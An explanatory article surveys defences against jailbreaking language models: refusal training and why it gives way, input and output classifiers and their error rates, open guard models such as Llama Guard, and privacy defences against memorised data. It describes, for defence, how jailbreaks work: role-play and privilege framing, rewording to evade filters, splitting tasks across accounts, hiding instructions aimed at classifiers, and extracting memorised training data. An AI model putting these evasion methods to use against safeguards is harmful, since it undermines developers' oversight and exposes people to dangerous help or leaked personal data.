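# Defences against jailbreaks: classifiers trained on malicious queries, and limits on what a model will share

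## What a jailbreak is and where a defence can act

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to withhold. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short fragment, called a token. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers try to withhold some kinds of help because a model that can explain school chemistry or repair a broken program may also be able to help someone make a poison or break into a network. A jailbreak usually needs no special access to the model, since the user only has to type a prompt.

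Developers use several defences at once. One is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score text as harmful or harmless. It can learn from earlier malicious queries to recognise new ones. Another is to limit what the model will share at all, for example by withholding personal data, dangerous knowledge or attack code. Developers use these measures because a simpler defence, training the model to refuse, is weak.

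### Refusal training and why it gives way

After initial training on a vast body of text, a model has broad abilities but no safety rules. Developers then train it further. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual methods. Staff collect sample conversations, some containing refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. People also compare pairs of answers, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. Sometimes an AI system grades the answers instead, using written principles. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, the model is typically trained on thousands of requests it should not answer and learns from them to recognise other forbidden requests, though only partly.

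The developer decides what is forbidden. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviours" for whatever a model's safety training teaches it to avoid, such as aiding crime, creating misinformation and leaking personal information.

But this training changes how the model tends to respond to requests and leaves its knowledge largely intact. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which fine-tuning a model on a few dozen harmful examples was enough to undo its refusals. A jailbreak reaches the same knowledge through the prompt alone, and Wei and colleagues offer two explanations of how.

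Wei and colleagues call one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and these goals usually agree. A prompt can set them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless or producing very unlikely text. The model may then comply with the harmful request. When Wei and colleagues altered the part of the prompt that they thought created this conflict, the model went back to refusing, which is decent evidence that the conflict had caused the failure.

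The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. The first round of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that no refusal example took. It follows these requests because nothing in its safety training resembles them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this problem as overfitting, meaning that refusals depend too closely on the patterns in the training examples. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

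Developers add new jailbreaks to the training set, which helps, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of a cat-and-mouse dynamic and says that a model trained hard to refuse starts turning away ordinary medical questions. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger does not resolve competing objectives, since the conflict is in what the training rewards, and that it may widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers. They conclude that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. This applies to every defence discussed below, because a disguised request gets through if the model can decipher it and the safeguard cannot.

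### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ enormously in how much restricted material they give access to. Wei and colleagues define success for a single request. The attacker takes a prompt P that the model would refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Wei and colleagues do not grade the response for accuracy, which suits a study of refusals but means that a vague or mistaken answer counts as a success.

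A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. The method must reliably get past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in the domain and draw out highly detailed and specific information, which in effect turns the model into one with no safeguards.

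They care about breadth because of the attacker they have in mind, a person without expertise who wants to carry out a long technical process, in chemistry for instance. That person cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the help has to be reliable. It also has to cover nearly all of the steps, with specific detail where a step requires it. Suppose a project needs answers to twenty restricted questions. An attacker using narrow jailbreaks would have to find twenty of them, while a single universal jailbreak would get most of the answers. For an expert who lacks only one answer, a narrow jailbreak may be enough.

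Studies classify jailbreaks differently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement from a non-profit that tests AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category below narrow harmful jailbreaks for minor ones that unblock only requests very unlikely to do harm. Others rate breadth by degree. The draft scale described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* runs from zero for a single target to three for unrelated categories of attack. How to rate jailbreaks is still disputed, so a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which definition of "universal" it uses.

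### Five places to intervene

A developer can intervene at five points between the first collection of training text and the arrival of an answer on someone's screen.

The earliest point where a defence can act is the training data. Developers can remove documents about weapons development, for example, before the model learns from them, and no prompt can extract knowledge that a model does not have. The Frontier Model Forum notes that much of this material is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Text about pathogens, for instance, is also used in vaccine research. The Forum adds that a model may work out a dangerous capability from harmless pieces, or a user may paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. Developers can instead try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning, but a modest amount of further training may bring it back.

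Next comes the model's own training, where refusals belong.

An input classifier acts on the request, reading what the user has typed before the model replies. This stops harm early, but the attacker chooses every word the classifier sees. If the attacker splits a malicious task into innocent-looking steps or spreads it across several accounts, there may be no single request worth blocking.

An output classifier checks the answer instead. This gives the defender an advantage, because an attacker can disguise a question fairly freely but the answer must still contain the harmful content in some usable form. The advantage is incomplete because an attacker can try to arrange an answer that makes no sense without the request. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block such attempts. A developer can also use an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together,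 or a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its text.

The last point where a defence can act is the user's account and its access rights. Developers can verify who someone is, offer riskier abilities only to approved users, watch for patterns of misuse over time and close accounts. For dual-use requests, this may be the only point where the relevant facts are available. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it can send the same words, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The Spokesman-Review reports that experts have doubts about monitoring, because companies must follow a huge volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users.

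Classifiers trained on malicious queries act mainly at the request and the answer. A developer can limit what a model will share at several points, by filtering the training data, training refusals, blocking answers that reproduce memorised passages, or reserving an ability for verified users. The two defences overlap because developers often use a classifier to enforce a limit. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by prompt, output and model, but leaves out the user's account, where much of the practical restriction happens.

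A developer can use all five points only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers or account checks. The copy keeps only the defences that the developer built in through the training data and changes to the model itself, and users can try to undo those by training the model further.

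### From a score to a decision

To build a classifier, a developer collects texts and gives each one a label y, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier computes a number z for each text and squeezes it into a score s between 0 and 1 with the formula

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)], over all the examples. For a harmful text the penalty is −ln s, which is about 0.05 if the score s is 0.95 and about 3 if it is 0.05, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful and use the reply, or the probability of a "yes", as the score. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this is easy to set up but costs more to run across a lot of traffic.

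The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks any text that scores above it or passes the text on for closer inspection. If the classifier blocks text above 0.80, it stops a text that scores 0.83 and lets through one that scores 0.79. Users see answers appear word by word, so the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues produces a new score at every token. The score estimates, from the part written so far, whether the full answer will turn out harmful. The system halts the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold, but by then the user may have read part of it.

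A classifier learns from examples, as a model does in refusal training, so it has the same problem of mismatched generalisation. If incoming queries stop resembling the training data, a change known as distribution shift, the classifier starts to miss malicious queries. It avoids the conflict of objectives because it is trained only to judge text, not to be helpful as well. A developer can also retrain it without changing the main model.

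### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well these defences work. Recall is the share of malicious exchanges that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, and each of these is a false positive. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Attack success rate, which Chen and colleagues list as a metric for evaluating jailbreaks, is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the withheld content.

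The first three are easy to confuse, and an example with invented numbers shows why the differences matter. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier flags 95 of the malicious exchanges and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of roughly 595 flags, 95 are correct, so precision is about 16% and about five in six flags fall on people who did nothing wrong.

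Precision is low because few of the exchanges are malicious (the base rate is low). If 10,000 of the million exchanges were malicious, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 95%. Precision measured on a test set that is half malicious is therefore a poor predictor of precision in daily use.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table uses the original traffic, with invented but plausible rates for a stricter and a looser setting.

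| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Malicious exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.005% | 20 | about 50 | about 62% |
| As above | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | about 500 | about 16% |
| Lower | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | about 5,000 | about 2% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches four more malicious exchanges and flags about 4,500 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four could have led to and on what a flag does to the user. A blocked reply is an annoyance, but a closed account is much worse, and a flag that is wrong five times in six is poor grounds for closing one. Some developers deliberately accept the extra false positives and block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Another option is a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute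 screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. In the example, the second classifier would check only 595 exchanges, about one in six of them malicious, and high precision is much easier to achieve at that base rate.

Attack success rate cannot be inferred from recall on everyday traffic, because testers usually calculate it from prompts built to evade the safeguards, and often against the whole system. If refusal training fails against one attempt in five and the classifier misses one in twenty, the success rate is 1%, but only if the two failures are unrelated. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review said that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That may hold for many jailbreaks, but attackers look for the exceptions, and a disguise that gets a prompt past refusal training may well get it past an input classifier too.

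Attackers can also try again. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer flagged every failed attempt and closed the account after the third, the chance would fall to about 14%, at least until the attacker opened another account.

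## 2022 to 2023: the first classifiers learned from user traffic

OpenAI was training a classifier on its users' queries before jailbreaks became a common problem. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published three months before the release of ChatGPT, described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for several kinds of unwanted content, such as hate and violence. The classifier had no category for jailbreaks, but it is relevant here because OpenAI trained it in a cycle in which each version helped choose the training examples for the next.

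### OpenAI's labelling loop

OpenAI began by defining five categories of content to flag (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as hateful content that threatens violence. The definitions excluded some related content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. Vague instructions lead people to label by personal judgement, and the classifier then learns from contradictory labels, so OpenAI met its labellers regularly to settle borderline cases.

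OpenAI trained the first version of the classifier on public datasets and on artificial examples of rare categories written by its language model GPT-3. Neither was a good substitute for real traffic. User prompts were usually much longer than the social media posts and Wikipedia text in public datasets. Markov and colleagues compared the sources of training data using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, with 1 as a perfect score. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hateful content in real traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.551, and adding a further 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.843.

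OpenAI used active learning to get those samples. It drew a large random batch of traffic, masked personal information and had the current classifier score every text. People could label only a small part of the batch, so OpenAI picked some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI then added the labelled texts to the training data, retrained the classifier and used the new version to score the next batch.

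Harmful texts are too rare for a purely random sample to supply enough examples. Only 0.017% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled contained threatening hate, or about one in 6,000. Markov and colleagues compared random sampling with active learning over three rounds, scoring 500,000 texts in each and sending about 2,000 to the labellers. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones. For threatening hate, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 examples in 2,000 texts compared with fewer than one. Active learning also produced a better classifier in every category.

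Labels were also harder to check because harmful texts were rare. A labeller who marked everything as harmless would agree with an auditor almost all the time. OpenAI's auditors therefore checked, for each category, ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored as probably harmful. The company also looked for possible labelling errors by splitting the training data in half, training a classifier on each half, and checking where its scores for the other half disagreed with the labels.

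Active learning can miss jailbreaks because a well-disguised harmful request may score near zero, so it is selected neither as a high-scoring text nor as an uncertain one. Only the random part of the sample can include it, and at the rates above that could take a very long time. A developer who wants to catch new jailbreaks has to look for them elsewhere and retrain the classifier on them.

### What public jailbreaks have in common

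Jailbreaks were easy to find in 2023 because people posted them online. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed with each other about which were jailbreaks.

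The collection has several patterns that a classifier could learn. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts. Many were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues grouped them by the number of edits needed to turn one into another and found 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine members. The larger families used recognisable techniques, such as giving the model a character to play, claiming special privileges or setting the conversation in a fictional world. A classifier trained on a few members of a family should easily detect a close copy.

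But none of these features makes a request harmful. Many people write long prompts or ask a chatbot to play a character, and Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary role-play and game prompts. The correlation between a jailbreak's length and its success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant, so an attacker might shorten a prompt to avoid a classifier without making it much less effective.

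Jailbreaks from the 11 larger families succeeded in 68.5% of attempts against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, but in only 10.3% against the November version. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 plus 1 equals, inside jailbreaks that had stopped working, and the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak text itself, though they could not tell from outside whether it was a classifier or further training.

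The safeguard was also easy to weaken. Changing 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreak from 47.7% to 85.7%, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. The average jailbreak gained less, succeeding about 27% to 39% of the time depending on the method of rewording, so most of the original protection survived.

Shen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint as an output classifier. It cut the average success rate on the March model by only 9.1 percentage points, partly because the test included malware, fraud and legal advice, and the endpoint had no categories for these. It did best on physical harm and hate speech, where it cut the success rate by 19.2 and 14.8 points. Even in those two categories, it missed most of the successful jailbreaks.

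### Llama Guard

In December 2023 Meta released a classifier with categories that developers could change. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest version of Meta's language model Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to judge conversations. Because the classifier began as a language model, it could take a written policy as input along with the text. Meta also published the weights, so developers could run the classifier on their own computers and train it further.

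Llama Guard's input consists of an instruction to classify either the user's request or the model's answer, a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The first word of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. The score is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as the first word.

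The standard list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances and self-harm. A service for pharmacists could delete the category on controlled substances or rewrite its description. This works only if the classifier's verdicts depend on the list it is given and not just on what Meta considered harmful. During training, Inan and colleagues therefore sometimes removed the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". They also removed irrelevant categories at random and shuffled the numbering.

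The training data was small by later standards. Inan and colleagues took opening requests from a public Anthropic dataset, had Llama models write both helpful answers and refusals, and asked Meta's red team to label the results. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled requests and answers for training. The full dataset had 3,915 requests about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about self-harm.

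The original results, in AUPRC, compare Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and with Perspective, an older tool for detecting abusive comments.

| Classifier | Meta's test: requests | Meta's test: answers | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

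Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test is weak evidence of a better classifier, because the test and training data came from the same collection and were labelled by the same rules. The other two columns are more informative. On OpenAI's own test, Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's endpoint when given only the names of OpenAI's categories, and scored higher, at 0.872, when Inan and colleagues added descriptions and a few examples to the input. All three tools did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots.

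Inan and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all of their training data was in English and that it did not cover every part of the policy. They also acknowledged that a classifier that follows written instructions may follow instructions hidden in the text it judges, so an attacker could try to manipulate both the classifier and the model it protects.

### The open classifiers that followed

Llama Guard is now mainly of historical interest. Meta replaced it with Llama Guard 2 and 3 in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025, and other organisations released competitors. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI that also detects whether an answer is a refusal, and its training data includes disguised requests as well as plain ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed in 2025. Training sets grew quickly, from 86,759 examples for WildGuard to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and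 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, according to a list of open classifiers in *TRACE* (2026). Some newer classifiers rely more heavily on the written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, so the developer has to write one.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared many of these classifiers on six sets of English prompts, using F1. This measure combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and is high only if both are high. Llama Guard 3 averaged 76.2 out of 100, and the newer Llama Guard 4 only 72.4. WildGuard reached 83.6 and the largest Qwen3Guard about 84. The paper's own new classifier had the highest average, 87.1, and the fact that the paper was introducing it is a reason for some caution about its ranking.

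Scores on established tests may also be too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public attack benchmarks, but on 33.8% of the 145 prompts Young wrote for the study. Young suspects that the training data included the public prompts or very similar ones.

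That is plausible but hard to establish from this comparison. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research, so they may have been more difficult for reasons other than being new. There were also few of them. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had a gap of only 6.5 points between public and new prompts, although a classifier that does badly on both can also have a small gap.

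In Young's test, the Llama Guard models flagged only between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts, while passing nearly all the harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with the F1 of 76 that Llama Guard 3 achieved in *OpenGuardrails*. One possible reason is that 500 of Young's prompts were jailbreaks that people had shared in 2022 and 2023, like those Shen and colleagues collected. Such a prompt often contains only the text meant to get past the safeguards, and the user adds the forbidden question later. A classifier built to detect violence or weapons may find neither in it, while a classifier trained on jailbreaks would flag it. Flagging it is correct if the developer wants to detect attempts to get past the safeguards, but not if the developer wants to detect only requests for harmful content.

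Young also saw two classifiers, Granite Guardian 3.2 and one from Nvidia, sometimes produce harmful content instead of a verdict. Inan and colleagues had warned that a classifier made from a language model might do this if someone used it as a chatbot.

### Learning the disguise instead of the harm

The central weakness of all these classifiers is that training rewards any feature that separates the two labels. If the harmful examples are mostly long role-play prompts and the harmless ones are short questions, a classifier can do well by detecting long role-play. It will then miss a harmful request in plain language and flag a harmless role-play game.

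OpenAI had run into this problem in 2022. An early version of its classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. It could also treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were hateful.

To find out how common such mistakes were, Markov and colleagues deleted words from training texts as long as the classifier still gave a high score. This left an average of about 16 characters out of 722. They judged that about 97% of these fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was usually responding to the right words. The remaining 3% included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. Unusual spacing inside a word could also confuse it. OpenAI added artificial examples to correct these faults, such as the same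 insult paired with a group of people and with a harmless object.

That is fairly reassuring for hate speech, where the harm is often in the words themselves. Jailbreaks are harder to detect because the disguise can take up most of the text. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier classifier built on BERT, a small language model, beat general moderation tools by using cues such as role-play framing and prompts that refer to themselves. Those cues help against known attacks, so a classifier that depends on them can look good in tests.

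*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence. It used 18 datasets with 105,000 texts to test classifiers in two ways. In the usual test, the classifier trains on part of every dataset and then judges the rest. In the second test, it trains on all but one dataset and then judges the one left out. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious text a higher score than a random harmless one, was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the second. The classifier therefore ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly in the usual test and about one in 11 when the dataset was new to it.

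The drop occurred because several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising where a text came from. For example, business emails from the company Enron were always harmless, and a classifier could identify them by their layout alone. Fomin found that between 28% and 44% of the features on which the classifiers relied most were shortcuts of this sort. A separate classifier identified the dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. The problem remained when Fomin looked only at datasets with both kinds of text, and standard methods for making classifiers ignore such shortcuts failed to close the gap. His classifiers were linear probes, so the exact figures may not apply to classifiers that read text, but those learn from many of the same datasets, which contain the same shortcuts.

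Output classifiers can pick up shortcuts as well. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a simple classifier that counted words in models' answers. The phrases it treated as the strongest signs of a successful jailbreak included "here are" and "you should", which are just as common in recipes. A modern classifier should do better than a word counter, but the study shows how well the style of an answer can predict the label when most harmful examples are instructions.

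Classifiers also flag harmless text that contains such cues, which suggests that they depend on them. *InjecGuard* (2024) looked at classifiers for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. Two leading classifiers flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore", which is common in these attacks. The researchers then built a test set, NotInject, from harmless sentences with one, two or three such trigger words.

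*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several general safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.54%, and Llama Guard 4 from none to 2.65%. The counts are small (four sentences for Qwen3Guard), but every sentence was harmless and the errors rose with the number of trigger words. Google's ShieldGemma made no mistakes on NotInject, but its F1 on WildGuard's test in *OpenGuardrails* was only about 54, and a classifier that flags too little will have few false positives.

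Ordinary users run into the same problem. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words like "bomb" or "Nazi party" could set off a filter in a discussion of history. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. A thief could ask nearly the same question, so even a careful human reader can't reliably tell the two apart by their wording.

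Newer classifiers handle these cases better. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set written to sound dangerous. On WildJailbreak, where the harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks, it caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Its precision there was 99%, but harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by roughly ten to one. In everyday traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, the same error rates would give much lower precision. People who write fiction or play text games with a chatbot would also get a disproportionate share of the false positives.

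## Since 2023: holding back personal data and memorised code

The classifiers of 2022 and 2023 detected text that is objectionable whoever receives it, such as a threat or instructions for making a weapon. Whether personal data should be shared depends on who receives it. A patient may need her own test results, but her employer has no right to the same text. Copied code poses a related problem, because the code itself doesn't show that somebody else wrote it first.

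### Three routes into an answer

Personal data can reach an answer because the model has memorised, and can reproduce, passages of its training data, which includes web pages with names, phone numbers and addresses. The data may also be in the conversation itself, if a user has pasted in a document or a password, or if an assistant can read the user's email. The model may also look up a named person on the web or infer something about them from other facts. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained for research on memorisation, reports that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed characteristics of the people chatting.

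Changing the training data or method only reduces memorisation, so it does not protect personal details in a document that the user supplies. To protect those, a developer can filter the answer or train the model to judge who should receive which details. A filter can catch a phone number from any source because it checks the finished text, but it is poorly suited to catching inferences. For example, a sentence saying that a colleague is probably pregnant contains no number or address to detect. The best defences against a model inferring personal details or finding them on the web are therefore training it to refuse and restricting what its search tool may look up.

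### Removing duplicates and personal details

The easiest defence against memorisation is to delete repeated text before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models regenerate a passage rises faster than the number of copies in the training data. For example, models regenerate a passage that appears ten times more than ten times as often as one that appears once. Models very rarely regenerated passages that occurred only once.

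But it is hard to find all the copies. A program that deletes exact duplicates misses versions with a different date or a changed word. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for such near copies in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Of the sequences that occurred 32 times, 10% had more than 32 additional near copies. This may help to explain why deduplication made little difference in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which compared models trained with and without it. Deduplication reduced the estimated number of extractable 50-token passages from 4.4 million to 4.1 million for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and left it at about 6.8 million for one with 6.9 billion. Nasr and colleagues blamed the coarse method of deduplication.

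The size of the training set also affects what a model memorises. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted biographies, book passages and other texts up to 256 times each. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so a password that appeared once was safer in the larger set. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. The researchers recommend diluting such data and placing it early.

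Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, give a reason not to rely on models forgetting personal data. They fine-tuned several models on text containing real email addresses, each of which appeared once, and the models still memorised some of them. Other addresses became extractable only later, after the model had trained on text with similar names. In some settings, these were up to a third of the memorised addresses. Borkar and colleagues then removed the later text that overlapped with the names in 177 such addresses and repeated the training. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable, which is good evidence that the overlapping text had made the others extractable.

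A developer can also remove personal details from the training data, much as some developers remove dangerous scientific knowledge. Google removed some personal details from the training data for its Gemma models. Removal is incomplete because detection tools miss some details and a model for use in hospitals may need others. Borkar and colleagues found that retraining a model without some people's details could lead it to memorise other people's, and that adding personal data could increase the extraction of existing data by a factor of about 7.5. A company that retrains a model after deleting one customer's records therefore has to test whether the new model reveals other people's.

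### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every set S of possible resulting models

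P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged.

Epsilon limits how much the example can change the result. If ε and δ are both 0, the result is equally likely with or without the example, so the model has learned nothing from it. If ε is 2, any outcome is at most about 7.4 times as likely with the example as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain medical record was in the training data. However they study the model, they can raise that estimate to about 7% at most, again ignoring δ. The factor rises quickly with ε, to about 3,000 when ε is 8 and almost 9 million when it is 16. These are worst cases, and a model with a large ε may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee is then too weak to give much assurance of that.

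To achieve this, the developer changes how the model is trained. Ordinary training calculates how a batch of examples should alter the model's parameters, then applies that change. Private training calculates the change for each example separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, adds them up and then adds random noise. The noise is large enough to obscure what any one example contributed, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

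*VaultGemma* (2025) describes the most prominent model of this kind, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released that year. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, because private fine-tuning doesn't protect data a model has already memorised. Google used very large batches, of about 518,000 sequences each, so that the noise added for privacy would obscure less of the useful signal.

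Google then gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorisation in about a million attempts, even when counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation. Performance fell substantially, as these percentages of correct answers show.

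| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, without privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

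The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one person. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. With seven copies, the effective ε is up to 14, which allows a factor of more than a million. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages gets essentially no formal protection. That may be acceptable for a company's switchboard, but a private number can also spread widely after a leak.

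In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles, then split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia page. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training had ended before anyone wrote the Wikipedia pages. VaultGemma had probably seen those pages in training but apparently gained little from them. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

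In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes over the data. Without private training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, whose huge batches reduce the effect of the noise, but the definition of differential privacy does predict that stronger privacy makes rare facts harder to learn. This applies to obscure public facts as well as private addresses, since both are rare.

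Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, some of them wrong, so the model tends to make something up rather than leave the missing fact out. An invented answer about a real person may do as much damage as a leaked one.

### What refusal hides

Most chatbot developers rely instead on training the model to decline requests for personal information. In late 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered memorised training data, including personal details, from a production chatbot whose training normally stopped it from repeating such data. They then measured how much memorised data the chat training had suppressed.

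The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from the chatbot, a version of GPT-3.5, and gave it the beginning of each. It correctly produced the next 50 tokens only 3.5% of the time. A sibling model with less conversational training did so 75% of the time. Both models had evidently memorised the same text during their initial training, and the later training had mostly changed how readily they reproduced it. The 75% applies to passages already known to be memorised, so it is not an estimate of how much of its training data the model could reproduce.

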